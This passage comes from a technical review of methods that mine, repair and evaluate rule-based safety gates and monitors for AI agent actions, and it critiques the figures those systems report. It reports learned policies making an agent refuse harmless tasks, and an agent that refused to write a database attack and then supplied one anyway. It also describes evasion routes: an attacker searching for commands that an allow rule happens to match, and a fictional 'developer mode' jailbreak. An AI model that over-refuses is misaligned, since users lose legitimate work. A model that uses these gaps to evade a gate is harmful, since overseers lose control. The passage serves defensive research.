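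Cotrini built the measure into a miner called Rhapsody, which also rejects any rule that covers a denied request and drops rules that have a shorter equivalent. On two Amazon access logs and one from a university computer lab, its rules authorised over 80% of the legitimate held-out requests in most cases, with almost no wrong authorisations. But search time grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and Cotrini considers fewer than 20 typical in access control. The designer of a gate with a hundred predicates would have to choose a subset before mining.

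A subtler difference is that Cotrini computes purity by dividing by all possible requests, not just the logged ones, so a request that nobody has made counts against any rule that would allow it. This works because a company can list its employees and permissions. A team can't list every shell command an agent might run, but it can list every combination of predicate values. With twelve true-or-false predicates, a rule with two conditions matches up to 1,024 combinations. Many of these are impossible, but if the log contains examples of only 60, the rule permits a lot of behaviour that nobody has observed.

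Testing on a held-out part of the log does not reveal this problem, because that part has the same gaps as the training data and an overly broad rule still passes. More than 95% of the requests in Cotrini's real logs were authorised, and the denied ones came mostly from human error rather than malice. Cotrini therefore adds unlogged requests to the test and penalises rules that authorise them. For an agent gate, a team would have to generate such cases or write them by hand.

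*VEPA (2026)*, which builds rules for agent guardrails, draws on this literature but lists reasons why agents are a harder case. The rules have to keep changing while the agent works, and each update can break behaviour that the old rules handled correctly. Candidate rules also have to summarise natural-language records instead of structured attributes.

The company mines an unordered set of rules, checks the reliability of every allow rule, and stops when no candidate passes. When run over the whole log, the finished set matches 6,000 of the 8,000 confident actions and 500 of the 2,000 that the confidence thresholds had removed. It therefore covers 6,500 of the 10,000 actions, or 65%, and the other 3,500 go to the fallback. Reviewers should start with the 500 low-confidence matches, because the purity figures don't include them.

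### Meta's rules for classifying data

Meta runs a similar pipeline in production, but it classifies data assets, not agent actions. An asset might be a table column, a log field or an input to a machine-learning model, and other software uses its category to decide how long to keep the data or who may read it. Names alone are a poor guide to the category, because a field called `age` may hold a person's age or the number of seconds before a cached item expires. Giving the language model the source code that defines the field stopped it from mistaking one meaning for the other, which rewording the prompt did not reliably do.

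Every asset first goes to a set of deterministic rules. If none matches, a language model classifies it from a short brief that ranks the evidence for and against each reading. According to Meta's June 2026 account, new rules come from patterns in the accumulated labels and decision records, in up to three stages:

| Stage | Form of rule | Minimum support | Minimum purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One field, such as a keyword, a numeric range or a namespace | 2 | 80% |
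| 2 | Conjunctions, for categories that stage 1 leaves uncovered | 10 | 95%, plus a stability check on random halves of the data |
| 3 | Conditions that a language model proposes | not stated | not stated |

Meta leaves the third stage off by default. The stability check in the second guards against patterns that depend on a few particular examples.

The first-stage thresholds are very loose. A rule with fewer than five matches reaches 80% purity only if all of them agree, so two assets with the same category and one field in common are enough. Meta uses these thresholds only to find candidates, and tests every candidate more strictly later. A gate that used the same thresholds would get far too many candidates. Any two actions picked at random from the company's log have an 89% chance of both being allowed, so almost any field they happened to share would produce an allow rule.

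Neither the language model nor the rule miner may use certain fields. The main example is an asset's existing privacy label, which would reveal the correct classification, as the exit codes did in the company's log. If the label were hidden only from the model, a mined rule could still use it. Rules that rely on other high-risk fields need explicit review.

A candidate then goes through these steps:

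1. Meta tests the rule on held-out assets with labels that people have reviewed. If it fails, the system bars it for a limited time.
2. The rule runs in shadow mode on production-like traffic, which means the system logs its answers but doesn't act on them.
3. A person reviews any rule that could change how Meta protects sensitive data.
4. The rule goes live only if it passes checks on quality, coverage and regressions.
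5. Meta revises or retires the rule if the pattern goes stale or its quality falls.

The reviewed labels in the first step matter because scores based on a model's own labels can mislead. One of Meta's optimisation runs seemed to be improving when engineers scored it against the same model's earlier answers, but scoring it against the reviewed labels showed that it had drifted away from the policy.

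The rules now decide about 85% of requests, and the language model handles the other 15%, using roughly 400 times as much compute per request. If a rule decision takes one unit of compute, the mixed system averages 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 400, or about 61 units per request, compared with 400 for the model alone. The model uses nearly all of those 61 units, so making the rules faster would save almost nothing, while each additional percentage point of coverage saves about four units per request. At the company's 65% coverage and the same compute ratio, the average would be about 141 units.

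In a talk at @Scale, its engineering conference, Meta described the goal as driving language-model use "toward near-zero". That seems optimistic for a coding agent, whose users keep bringing it new projects and tools.

In one deployment, coverage stopped rising even though Meta kept adding rules. A bug in how the system handled masked fields during rule evaluation made some rules fail silently, so the assets they should have matched went to the language model. Fixing it raised coverage at once and significantly cut the number of model calls. The bug wasted computing but probably did little harm, because the model still classified the assets. In a gate that allows any action no rule matches, the same bug would disable block rules without anyone noticing. Counting matches per rule would help catch it, since a rule that matched 60 logged actions and then none in a month of similar traffic is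 probably broken.

In the other incident, a broad new rule raised coverage but lowered recall on a sensitive category, so the system recognised a smaller share of the assets that belonged there. Meta caught this in shadow mode and narrowed the rule before it affected live decisions. The company's rule for file edits could cause the same problem without its condition about tracked files. Dropping that condition would add 200 actions to the rule's coverage but also allow 48 more of the 440 actions that the classifier confidently blocked. Recall on blocks would fall by 11 percentage points, while overall agreement with the classifier would still look excellent.

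Meta does not publish error rates for any category, so outsiders can't tell how often the rules, which make 85% of decisions, are correct. It also doesn't publish the number of rules, the size of the reviewed test set or the thresholds for going live. A separate team at Meta chose the design over three alternatives for being more consistent and easier to debug, but Meta gives no figures for that comparison either. Meta reports early experiments using the same techniques to oversee agents. This will be harder because data fields are not usually designed to evade the classifier, whereas an attacker who has hijacked an agent can look for commands that an allow rule happens to match.

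## Repairing rules with counterexamples and model proposals

The software company's miner built its rules from nothing. Many teams already have rules, however, and any rule set goes out of date as tools and projects change. Repair starts from the rules in force and edits them in a loop:

1. Run the rules on labelled actions.
2. Collect the counterexamples. These are harmless actions that the rules blocked (false blocks) and harmful actions that they allowed (false permits).
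3. Propose edits that would fix some of them.
4. Score each edited rule set on all the labelled actions, and keep the best one only if it beats the current rules.
5. Repeat until no edit improves the score.

Researchers who study automatic programming call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Scoring on all the labelled actions matters because an edit that fixes three false blocks may let ten harmful actions through. The check is ordinary code, so it gives the same result whether the edit came from a search program, a language model or an engineer. Mistakes in the labels can still make it accept a bad edit or reject a good one.

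### AutoSpec's edits

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this loop to repair expert-written rules for two agents, one that runs Python code and one that controls a simulated household robot. Each rule describes something unsafe. A recorded session, or trace, counts as unsafe if any rule matches any of its steps and safe otherwise, so the rules never abstain. People labelled whole traces because a reviewer can often see that a session went wrong without knowing which step caused it.

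AutoSpec has four edit operators, shown here on block rules for the company's agent:

| Operator | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AddConjunct | Adds a condition | "Block force-pushes" becomes "block force-pushes to main" |
| AddException | Adds a condition that must be false | "Block force-pushes to main" gains "unless the user asked for this push" |
| AddDisjunct | Adds another rule | "Block pushes that delete a remote branch" joins the set |
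| Relax | Removes a condition | "Block recursive deletions outside the project" becomes "block deletions outside the project" |

AddConjunct and AddException narrow a rule, which fixes false blocks. In the company's log, limiting the force-push rule to the main branch cut its disagreements with the classifier from 24 to 2, and the exception would remove those 2. AddDisjunct and Relax make the rules match more actions, which fixes false permits.

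The harder part is choosing the predicates. AutoSpec has 16 to 24 per domain, and a good repair may need several edits at once, so trying every combination would take too long. It narrows the choice with inductive logic programming (ILP), which *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025) describes as learning logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Given background knowledge B, a basic ILP program looks for a hypothesis H such that:

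- B and H together imply every positive example;
- B and H together imply none of the negative examples.

In AutoSpec, the positive examples are the false permits, the negative examples are the false blocks, and B records which predicates held at each step. ILASP, an ILP program, finds the combination of the fewest predicates that fits the examples. Preferring fewer predicates reduces the risk of fitting a coincidence in a handful of traces.

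AutoSpec uses ILP's output only for its predicates. It turns them into candidate edits with the four operators, then scores every candidate by replaying all the labelled traces. The replay is necessary because ILP uses only the current mistakes, so its output could be wrong on traces that the rules already handle correctly.

### The network-call example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the loop with a rule that flags any script making a network call, tested on 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces. In the first round, AutoSpec finds that the rule has wrongly flagged nine scripts that used a package manager to fetch software. It adds an exception for package managers, which raises precision (the share of flagged traces that are unsafe) to 0.75. The rule still catches nine unsafe scripts, so a precision of 0.75 implies that it also still flags three safe ones.

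The tenth unsafe script sends credentials out through a subprocess, which the network-call predicate does not detect. In the second round, ILP finds that this script reads credentials and contacts an external host, while the false blocks do not. AutoSpec adds this combination as a new branch:

flag if (network call AND NOT package manager) OR (reads credentials AND contacts an external host)

The new branch would never fire, because a rule in AutoSpec tests one step at a time, and the script in the example reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another. The branch would work if one predicate checked earlier steps in the session, for example "the agent has read credentials earlier". AutoSpec permits such predicates, but someone has to write them.

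The scoring is also a poor fit for a gate. AutoSpec ranks candidates by F1 and uses precision, the number of unresolved counterexamples and the number of rules only to break ties. With c unsafe traces caught, b false blocks and p false permits,

F1 = 2c / (2c + b + p)

The original network rule catches nine unsafe scripts, misses one and wrongly flags 12, for an F1 of 0.58. If the package-manager exception also let two attacks through, say because they installed a malicious package, the edited rule would catch seven, miss three and wrongly flag three. Its F1 would rise to 0.70, so AutoSpec would accept the edit even though it tripled missed attacks. A gate should reject any edit that adds a false permit unless a person has approved it.

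### AutoSpec's results

The code dataset has 191 traces. The 91 unsafe ones come from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky code, and GPT-5.1-Codex generated the 100 safe ones. The robot dataset has 100 traces, of which 52 are unsafe. Ma and colleagues compared AutoSpec with the original expert rules, a language-model classifier that received five labelled examples of each class, the same loop without ILP, and random edits:

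| Method | Code F1 | Code false blocks / permits | Robot F1 | Robot false blocks / permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.698 | 31 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.813 | 0 / 12 | 0.881 | 9 / 4 |
| Loop without ILP | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 | 0 / 26 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 32 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 2 / 0 | 0.933 | 4 / 3 |

The expert rules flagged too much code and too little robot behaviour. They are written in the rule language of *AgentSpec* (2025), which reported that its rules eliminated hazardous actions in robot tasks. Here the expert rules caught only 17 of 52 unsafe robot traces, so the good result in *AgentSpec* did not carry over to this set of tasks.

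AutoSpec improved on both sets of rules, but some of the printed figures don't match the counts. The code test contained 38 unsafe traces, so catching all of them with two false blocks gives a precision of 38/40, or 0.95, and an F1 of 0.974. The paper reports 0.960 and 0.980, which would fit 48 unsafe traces, but the difference is too small to matter much.

The robot result is a bigger concern. Ma and colleagues say they tested on held-out traces, but the robot counts add up to 52 unsafe traces, all of those in the dataset. Unless the loop learned only from safe traces, the test must have included traces it had already used. AutoSpec's two F1 scores also match, to three decimals, those from a separate experiment that measured performance on the training traces. They match even though the code rules in that experiment started from a different rule, one that matched nothing. The headline scores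 of 0.98 and 0.93 are therefore probably training scores, at least for the robot.

A third experiment is better evidence. The loop learned from 70% of the traces, and its rules scored 0.957 on the remaining code traces and 0.842 on the remaining robot traces. For the robot, the reported precision of 0.800 and recall of 0.889 most likely mean that the rules missed two of 18 unsafe traces and flagged four of 12 safe ones. The learned rules are still a large improvement on the expert rules, but they block many safe traces, and 30 traces are too few to estimate the false-block rate precisely.

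The code score also depends on how the safe traces were made. They were generated from prompts for harmless operations that resembled the risky ones but avoided triggering the security predicates. AutoSpec builds rules from such predicates, so this makes safe and risky traces easier to separate. The prompts didn't always work, since the expert rules flagged 31 safe traces in the test. But real harmless work often triggers these predicates (deleting a build folder is a destructive operation), so false blocks would probably be more common in practice.

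The evidence that ILP helps is more convincing. Without it, the loop did worse than the unrepaired expert rules on code because it overfitted its training traces. The paper's claim of "up to 4.8×" higher F1 is less informative, since it comes from the training traces and the rule that matched nothing. In the same experiment, allowing only one edit at a time cut F1 from 0.98 to 0.72. Fixing a false permit often creates new false blocks, so a useful repair may require two edits that would each fail the check alone.

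Rules also seem easier to correct by hand. Ten practitioners rated how easily they could modify each approach, and gave AutoSpec's rules 4.83 out of 5 and the classifier 2.73.

### If a classifier supplied the labels

AutoSpec's labels come from people, so its scores measure correctness. If the labels came from a classifier instead, the scores would measure fidelity to the classifier, and a "counterexample" would be any action on which the rules and the classifier disagreed. The loop could then damage a correct rule by changing it to match a classifier error.

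Suppose an engineer at the software company had written a rule that blocks the deletion of untracked files unless the agent created them. The 80 runs of `git clean -fdx` match this rule, but the classifier confidently and wrongly allowed them all, so the rule has 80 false blocks according to the classifier's labels. ILP would easily find the predicate these runs share, and AutoSpec would add the exception "unless the command is `git clean`". The rule's score would go up, but it would no longer protect users' new source files from `git clean`. With human labels, none of the 80 blocks would count as a mistake.

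Scattered label errors cause a different problem. Basic ILP has to fit every example, so one wrong label can force extra predicates into the answer or leave no answer. *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning* describes versions for noisy data that minimise a total penalty instead, so they can leave a few odd examples unexplained. That would help with three stray verdicts on `npm test`, but not with 80 identical errors, because ignoring them all would add more to the penalty than adding the exception would.

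Eighty identical errors also look like more evidence than they are. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes agents that track their progress through a task using unreliable labels. When an agent stayed where it was and received the same label again, it learned nothing new, but its belief that it had reached the next stage rose from 0.65 to 0.96 because the update rule treated the repeated label as independent evidence. Repeated verdicts from one classifier on the same command aren't independent evidence either.

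Classifier labels are plentiful, though, and they apply to single actions, so the loop could identify which step to fix. A sensible compromise is to let the classifier label the log and have people label only the actions where it disagrees with a rule, before the loop treats them as counterexamples. The company's allow rules are at least 99% pure and its block rules at least 95%, so they disagree with the classifier on fewer than 100 of the 6,000 confident actions they match. A reviewer could read them all in about a day. The team would still need to sample each rule's matches to catch mistakes that the rules and the classifier share.

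### Edits proposed by a language model

ILP can only recombine existing predicates to fit particular examples, whereas a language model may also identify what several failures have in common. If an agent leaked confidential files to three different outside addresses, a model could propose a rule against sending such files to any address outside the organisation. The optional third stage of Meta's rule mining uses a model for a similar purpose.

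*Think Before You Act* reports a simple version of this repair for its airline agent. A model had written Python checks for calls that change bookings, and the developers ran these checks on logged calls from training tasks. They then showed the model up to 16 flagged calls, with the records behind each one, and asked it to correct the code. On held-out tasks, this single round cut false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct calls. But a model that sees only flagged calls is likely to loosen the checks, so a team should also test the corrected checks on calls that were actually wrong.

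Models can also make rules too strict. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) found that models editing safety rules tended to tighten numerical limits and sometimes added constraints that the specification did not support. The edited rules looked safer but ruled out normal operation. This is a good reason not to let a model approve its own edits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) likewise recommends that self-improving agents keep deterministic checks in control and use the model as an adviser.

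### VEPA: proposal, checks and activation

*VEPA*, from researchers at Google and the University of North Carolina, separates these roles most clearly. It describes each action with eight typed fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each rule combines conditions on these fields with a verdict of allow or refuse, and the policy abstains if no rule matches. This rule format is closer to the company's gate than AutoSpec's, which has only block rules.

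After each batch of labelled feedback, a language model sees some of the policy's failures and some of its correct decisions. It proposes a patch that can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. A program then checks two things:

- **Form.** Every condition must use a field and value that the schema allows.
- **Conflicts.** No allow rule may overlap a refuse rule.

The conflict check covers every action the fields can describe, including ones nobody has logged. For example, "allow pushes" and "refuse force-pushes to main" would fail the check because both rules match a force-push to main. The model would receive such an action as a counterexample and could then limit the allow rule to other pushes.

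This admission check does not use past cases. The program then replays past cases only to rank the policies that passed. Each policy gets one F1 score on the recent failures and another on the cases that the old policy decided correctly. After up to 30 proposals, the program chooses the policy whose lower score is highest.

This choice is less cautious than AutoSpec's. The old policy scores zero on the failures by definition, so almost any patch that fixes some of them will replace it. Suppose a patch scores 0.6 on 50 failures and 0.9 on 1,000 correct cases. If those scores were simply the fraction of cases handled correctly, the patch would fix 30 mistakes and create 100, yet it would still replace the old policy. It would be safer to keep an edit only if it beats the best overall score so far, as *SHE* (2026) does for its evolving safety rules.

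VEPA has one more safeguard. A rule that passes the checks stays inactive until enough labelled cases support it. If s cases agree with the rule and c contradict it, VEPA models the rule's error rate q as

q ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

and activates the rule once the median of this distribution is at most 5%. That takes 13 supporting cases with no contradictions, about 32 with one, or about 51 with two. VEPA deactivates the rule if later contradictions push the median back up.

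A median is a weak standard because, under the same model, there is still a 49% chance after 13 supporting cases that the true error rate is above 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 cases, close to the company's minimum support of 60 for allow rules. The count also treats repeated cases as independent, so 13 runs of `git clean -fdx` that the classifier labeled "allow" would be enough to activate a rule allowing it.

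### What VEPA achieved

The tests used three benchmarks of recorded agent behaviour, with 3,293 cases in total. In each round, VEPA judged new cases and then received the benchmark's labels for half of them. By the last round, its active rules decided about 80% to 89% of new cases, depending on the benchmark. On the cases the rules decided, VEPA's F1 score (the average of its scores for allowing and refusing) was 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.02 and 0.09 higher than the best alternative.

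On a mixture of all three benchmarks, VEPA reached 0.86. LiSA, which stores lessons as text for a model to read, reached 0.80, and RIPPER reached 0.79 when the developers retrained it each round. VEPA's updates turned 3.8% of previously correct decisions into wrong ones, compared with 8.5% for LiSA and 12.7% for RIPPER. In a test that counted every abstention as an error, removing the form and conflict checks lowered F1 by 0.13, while immediately activating every rule lowered it by 0.03.

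These scores are too low for a gate that runs on rules alone. The benchmarks have roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, so an F1 of 0.81 or 0.76 means about a fifth to a quarter of the rules' decisions were wrong. The company's error limits are 2% for allow verdicts and 5% for blocks. The error rate also far exceeds VEPA's own 5% target for active rules, even allowing for the weaker early rounds included in the scores.

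One likely reason is that the model writes a new rule to fit past failures, and VEPA then counts those same failures as support for the rule. The paper acknowledges that this makes the evidence look too good, and suggests counting only feedback that arrives after the rule exists. A team repairing gate rules should probably do this from the start, even though new rules would take longer to become active.

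VEPA was fairly robust to label noise. With a tenth of the labels flipped at random, it reached 0.81, while the best text-based alternative reached 0.77. When the errors fell only on prompt-injection cases, it led the best alternative by 0.02. A classifier's mistakes tend to cluster, so they would probably be more like the errors in the second test.

The rules run in about 0.25 milliseconds, but a language model first has to fill in the eight fields, and it can make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker's text. VEPA records missing information as "unknown", which satisfies a condition such as "the recipient is not external" unless the rule explicitly excludes unknown values, so every allow rule should exclude them.

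### When the predicates are the problem

AutoSpec and VEPA both work with a fixed set of predicates, so no edit to a rule can separate two actions that have the same predicate values. Ma and colleagues suggest using the counterexamples that remain at the end to identify missing predicates.

*SemTree* (2026) automates part of this for rules built from questions that a model answers. In each round, a language model reads the cases that the current decision tree got wrong and proposes eight new questions. The system also chooses a repair based on the cause of the error. It rewords an ambiguous question, uses a wrong answer as training data for the model that gave it, and changes the tree if the answers were right but the combination was wrong. Diagnosing errors this way would also be useful for coded predicates. If a path parser wrongly classifies a file as inside the project, the team should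 fix the parser, because adding an exception to the rule would only hide the bug.

### Self-Evolving Defense: policies that a model reads

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) also learns policies from failures, but these policies are text for a language model to read, not code to execute. Each policy has a scope, a list of warning signs and a list of responses. For each request, the system retrieves up to three policies with similar wording, plus the more general policies above them, and inserts them into the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions). The agent's own model then decides whether a policy applies. In one group of tests, a separate guard also classified tool calls as safe or unsafe before they ran.

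After each session, a judge reads the full record. The judge is the same base model as the agent, running in a separate call. If the judge finds harm, a model writes up to three new policies based on the failure.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the method cut the success rate of planted instructions on AgentDojo from 49.0% to 0.42%, and the agent completed just as many ordinary tasks. On RedCode, the share of risky requests the agent carried out fell from 95.6% to 11.3%. These figures measure what a live agent did, so they are not comparable with AutoSpec's scores on recorded traces. Text can also describe attacks that would be hard to express as predicates, such as a fictional "developer mode" with no restrictions.

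The drawback is that the model can fail to apply a policy or misapply it, which Le and colleagues call an "enforcement miss". In one case, the agent emailed customer feedback to an outside address even though its prompt contained a relevant policy. In another, it declined to write a database attack, then gave a working example while explaining the syntax. A coded rule against sending customer records to outside addresses would have blocked the email every time, provided that its predicates detected the records and the outside address.

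Self-Evolving Defense also shows that a model's labelling mistakes can produce policies that make an agent refuse harmless tasks. Some harmless tasks in AgentHarm include steps that look criminal out of context, such as paying an investigator through a hidden web service. The judge labelled some of these sessions harmful, and the resulting policies made the agent refuse similar tasks. The agent's score on harmless tasks was 66.9% without policies, 64.7% with a fixed set learned from real attacks, and 63.1% when the system kept learning policies during the harmless tasks. The losses are small, but the system stores only sessions that the judge labels harmful, so it has no harmless sessions to replay against a new policy before using it.

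## Why rules leave part of the traffic undecided

The software company's rules decide 6,500 of the 10,000 logged actions. For the other 3,500 (35%), its coverage gap, either no rule matches or the matching rules disagree. Meta's rules leave a smaller gap, 15%, to a language model, but they apply to data fields, which probably vary less than a coding agent's commands.

Whether the company can shrink the gap depends on why each action is in it. A program can sort the actions by applying these tests in order:

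1. If the classifier's confidence was below the threshold, or its verdict was "review", the classifier was unsure.
2. If an allow rule and a block rule both match, the rules conflict.
3. If confident actions with exactly the same predicate values received both verdicts, in a mix too even for any rule to reach the minimum purity, the predicates cannot express the difference.
4. Otherwise, the pattern is too rare to reach the minimum support.

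For the invented log, suppose the result is:

| Cause | Actions | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier was unsure | 1,500 | Human labels, or a classifier with more information |
| The pattern is too rare | 1,200 | A longer log, or extra queries to the classifier |
| The predicates cannot express the difference | 700 | New predicates |
| Rules conflict | 100 | A decision about which rule should win |

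The first row counts the 1,500 actions that the confidence thresholds removed and that no rule happens to match. A longer log won't help, because it would contain doubtful actions at about the same rate. Human labels might help, because reviewers agreed with about three quarters of the low-confidence allow verdicts they checked. Some of these actions are therefore routine and could support a rule once people have labelled enough of them. In other cases, the classifier lacks necessary information. For example, it cannot determine what `rm -rf "$OUT"` deletes, but a gate that looks up the variable just before the command runs could.

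Rare patterns become less of a problem as the log grows. An allow rule needs 60 matching actions, so a pattern that makes up a share p of the confident actions needs a log with about 60 / p confident actions. For a pattern with a 0.1% share, that is 60,000 confident actions, or 7.5 times what the company has. In the meantime, the company could generate more examples and run the classifier on them, as TREPAN does.

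Real agents use a few commands very often and many others rarely. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted 153,496 commands that changed something or ran code, and twelve command names accounted for 92% of them. *GenericAgent* (2026) found a similar pattern in Claude Code's tool calls, where four tools made up 92%. These figures understate the problem, because one command name can cover very different actions. A quarter of the 153,496 commands started Python, Node or Bash, which can run almost any code. A rule for "runs a Python script" would have plenty of support but give little information about what the script does.

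Conflicts between rules are the easiest to fix. If one rule blocks force-pushes to main and another allows pushes the user requested, both match a requested force-push to main. The action stays undecided until someone chooses which rule takes priority and adds an exception to the other. Static analysis, which examines rules without running them, can find such contradictions before deployment, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes.

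### The error floor for twin actions

The 700 actions that the predicates cannot separate are the hardest part of the gap. These actions have the same predicate values as others that deserve the opposite verdict, so neither a longer log nor a better extraction method would let rules separate them.

It is easy to calculate the least damage this can do. Sort the labelled actions into groups with identical predicate values. Suppose group u contains aᵤ actions labelled "allow" and bᵤ labelled "block". If the rules allow the group, they get bᵤ actions wrong, and if they block it, they get aᵤ wrong. Either way, they get at least the smaller number wrong. With N actions in total, rules that decide every action therefore have an error rate of at least

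floor = (1 / N) × Σ min(aᵤ, bᵤ)

where the sum runs over all the groups. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) proves this for ordered rule lists and uses it to abandon lists that cannot beat the best one found so far. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) proves the same result for decision trees. The argument also applies to a neural network if the predicate values are its only input.

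The meaning of the floor depends on whose labels go into it. With the classifier's labels, it limits fidelity, and with reviewers' labels, it limits correctness. Suppose the company's 700 actions fall into three groups, counted here with the classifier's labels:

| Actions with identical predicate values | Allowed | Blocked | Fewest possible disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads to an approved host | 260 | 40 | 40 |
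| Reads of a stored secret | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Installations of a new package | 170 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 580 | 120 | 120 |

Rules that decided all 700 actions would disagree with the classifier at least 120 times. That is only 1.5% of the 8,000 confident actions, but the rules could reach that minimum only by allowing all three groups. They would then allow 120 actions that the classifier had blocked, which is 27% of its confident blocks.

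Giving more weight to dangerous mistakes would prevent them only by blocking actions that the classifier allowed. If wrongly allowing an action is ten times as bad as wrongly blocking one, the best choice for each group is to block it, which would stop 580 such actions. Abstaining avoids both kinds of mistake but leaves 700 actions undecided.

A new predicate can lower the minimum number of disagreements. In the secrets example, the company might add "the user asked the agent to debug the service that uses this secret". Suppose this is true for 148 of the 150 allowed reads and one of the 50 blocked reads. Splitting the reads by this predicate lowers the minimum from 50 to 3, and both groups are pure enough and large enough for a rule.

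But adding predicates also makes the groups smaller. The 300 uploads might go to twelve hosts, with about 25 uploads each. Adding a predicate for each host could separate the verdicts perfectly and still produce no allow rules, because no host has 60 uploads.

For the same reason, a measured floor of zero is unreliable when there are many predicates. With 100 predicates, most logged actions may have a row of values that no other action shares. The floor is then zero because no group of actions with identical rows contains both verdicts, but the next action with one of those rows could still deserve the opposite verdict.

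### AgentTrust v2

Yang's AgentTrust v2, from June 2026, is one of the few published systems that turn a model's confident verdicts on agent actions into rules. Its verdicts are allow, warn, block and review. Code first removes common disguises from a command, such as hexadecimal escapes. The rules then run, and a language-model judge handles the actions they don't decide. The judge can escalate a verdict, such as from allow to block, only if its confidence clears a threshold, which Yang sets by hand for each model.

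The system learns differently from two kinds of threat. Yang calls a threat lexical if a fixed piece of text is enough to recognize it, such as `rm -rf /` or a request to make a storage folder public. When the judge confidently identifies a new one, the system adds an exact-match or text-pattern rule for it. Yang calls a threat semantic if harmful and harmless actions look alike. For example, `kubectl get secret` reads a stored password or key from a server cluster, and an engineer debugging a program may run the same command as a thief. For these threats, the system stores past cases and gives the judge similar ones along with each new action.

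The judge uses the stored cases only as information, because reusing their verdicts directly didn't work. Copying the verdict of the most similar stored action was right about 58% of the time, roughly as often as always choosing the most common verdict. No similarity threshold produced a subset with 95% precision. A stored verdict is in effect a rule that covers one action and others very similar to it, so it also fails on twins.

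#### Two judges instead of one

Stored cases also spread the judge's mistakes. Yang tested this on 98 actions:

| Stored cases | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Cases with the judge's own verdicts | 72% |
| Cases with correct labels | 79% |
| Cases on which two judges agreed | 84% |

Requiring Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 to agree raised the share of stored verdicts that were correct from 70% to 97%, but it meant discarding 38% of the cases. This is promising for rule extraction, where wrong labels lead to wrong rules. However, both judges come from Anthropic, so they may share some mistakes.

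The accuracy gain is less certain than the improvement in the labels. It amounts to about 13 more correct verdicts, and the cases that passed the two-judge test helped more than cases with correct labels, which Yang had treated as the upper limit. Chance probably explains part of that. The figures are also consistent with the test set being four categories from Yang's main test, where Opus 4.8 got about 86% of the same actions right without any stored cases, so using the stronger judge alone might have worked just as well.

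#### Fewer calls to the judge

Yang simulated 30 streams of 1,500 actions each to measure how much the new rules saved. Over a stream, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44%. The judge's accuracy on semantic cases rose from 71% to 80%, but overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 85%.

A drop of six points is modest, but Yang expects larger savings on real traffic because the test actions included an unusually large share of semantic threats. That is plausible, but the simulation may also overstate how well the rules work. Yang drew the 45,000 actions repeatedly from a small test set and reused verdicts recorded earlier. If the source was the external set of 189 actions, as Yang's discussion suggests, each action appeared about eight times per stream. A rule that matches only an exact command works well with that much repetition, but real agents keep varying their commands.

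The resampling also weakens the main safety result, which is that the system never blocked a harmless action outright in 45,000 cases. The error rates imply that 58 of the 189 actions are harmless. Zero blocks among 58 is consistent with a true rate as high as 5%, and resampling the same 58 doesn't narrow that range. The gate can't guarantee zero such blocks because it has no advance information about which actions are harmless, though Yang calls their absence an invariant of the design. The result also excludes warnings and reviews of harmless actions.

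### Is the limit structural?

Yang's central claim is that no amount of rule-writing can handle semantic threats. The evidence comes from three test sets. The first version of AgentTrust had used two of them, and the existing rules were right on 95.4% of the 630 actions in the larger one. Yang built the third set, of 189 actions, independently of the rules, and a second annotator who hadn't seen the original labels agreed closely with them. On this set, the rules were right only 48.1% of the time, while the three best judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

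Yang then wrote an extra pack of rules for cloud services, Kubernetes and build pipelines, using separate development data. With the pack, the rules' accuracy on the 189 actions rose to 56.1%. The reported percentages make it possible to work out how many actions each category contained:

| Category | Yang's label | Actions | Original rules | With the pack | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent shell changes | lexical | 22 | 73% | 77% | 82% |
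| File configuration | mixed | 24 | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Cloud permissions and secrets | mixed | 20 | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Outgoing network traffic | semantic | 23 | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Build pipelines | semantic | 25 | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Software packages | semantic | 20 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitoring | semantic | 27 | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | semantic | 28 | 29% | 29% | 86% |

The pack improved two categories labelled semantic by 12 or 13 points, and these two contain six of the 15 additional actions it got right. Yang emphasises the last three rows, where the pack changed nothing, and says that it moved the semantic categories by zero points, which is not true of these two.

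The three rows that didn't change also have a simpler explanation. The pack covered cloud services, Kubernetes and build pipelines, so it was unlikely to help with databases or software packages. The monitoring category, judging by its name in the data, consists largely of harmless actions that look suspicious, and adding rules against dangerous commands can't correct false alarms. The pack still cut the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed from 52.9% to 33.3%, without adding false alarms. That is a large gain for a single pack, though it is only about 17 actions.

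The judges' scores are further evidence against a structural limit. If the harmful and harmless actions were identical in everything the gate receives, the error floor would apply to the judges too. On the 98 actions from the two-judge test, the table shows that the original rules got about 45% right and Opus 4.8 got about 86%. Always choosing the most common verdict would get about 58%. Unless Opus 4.8 received context that the rules did not, most of the information needed was in the action itself, and the rules did not use it.

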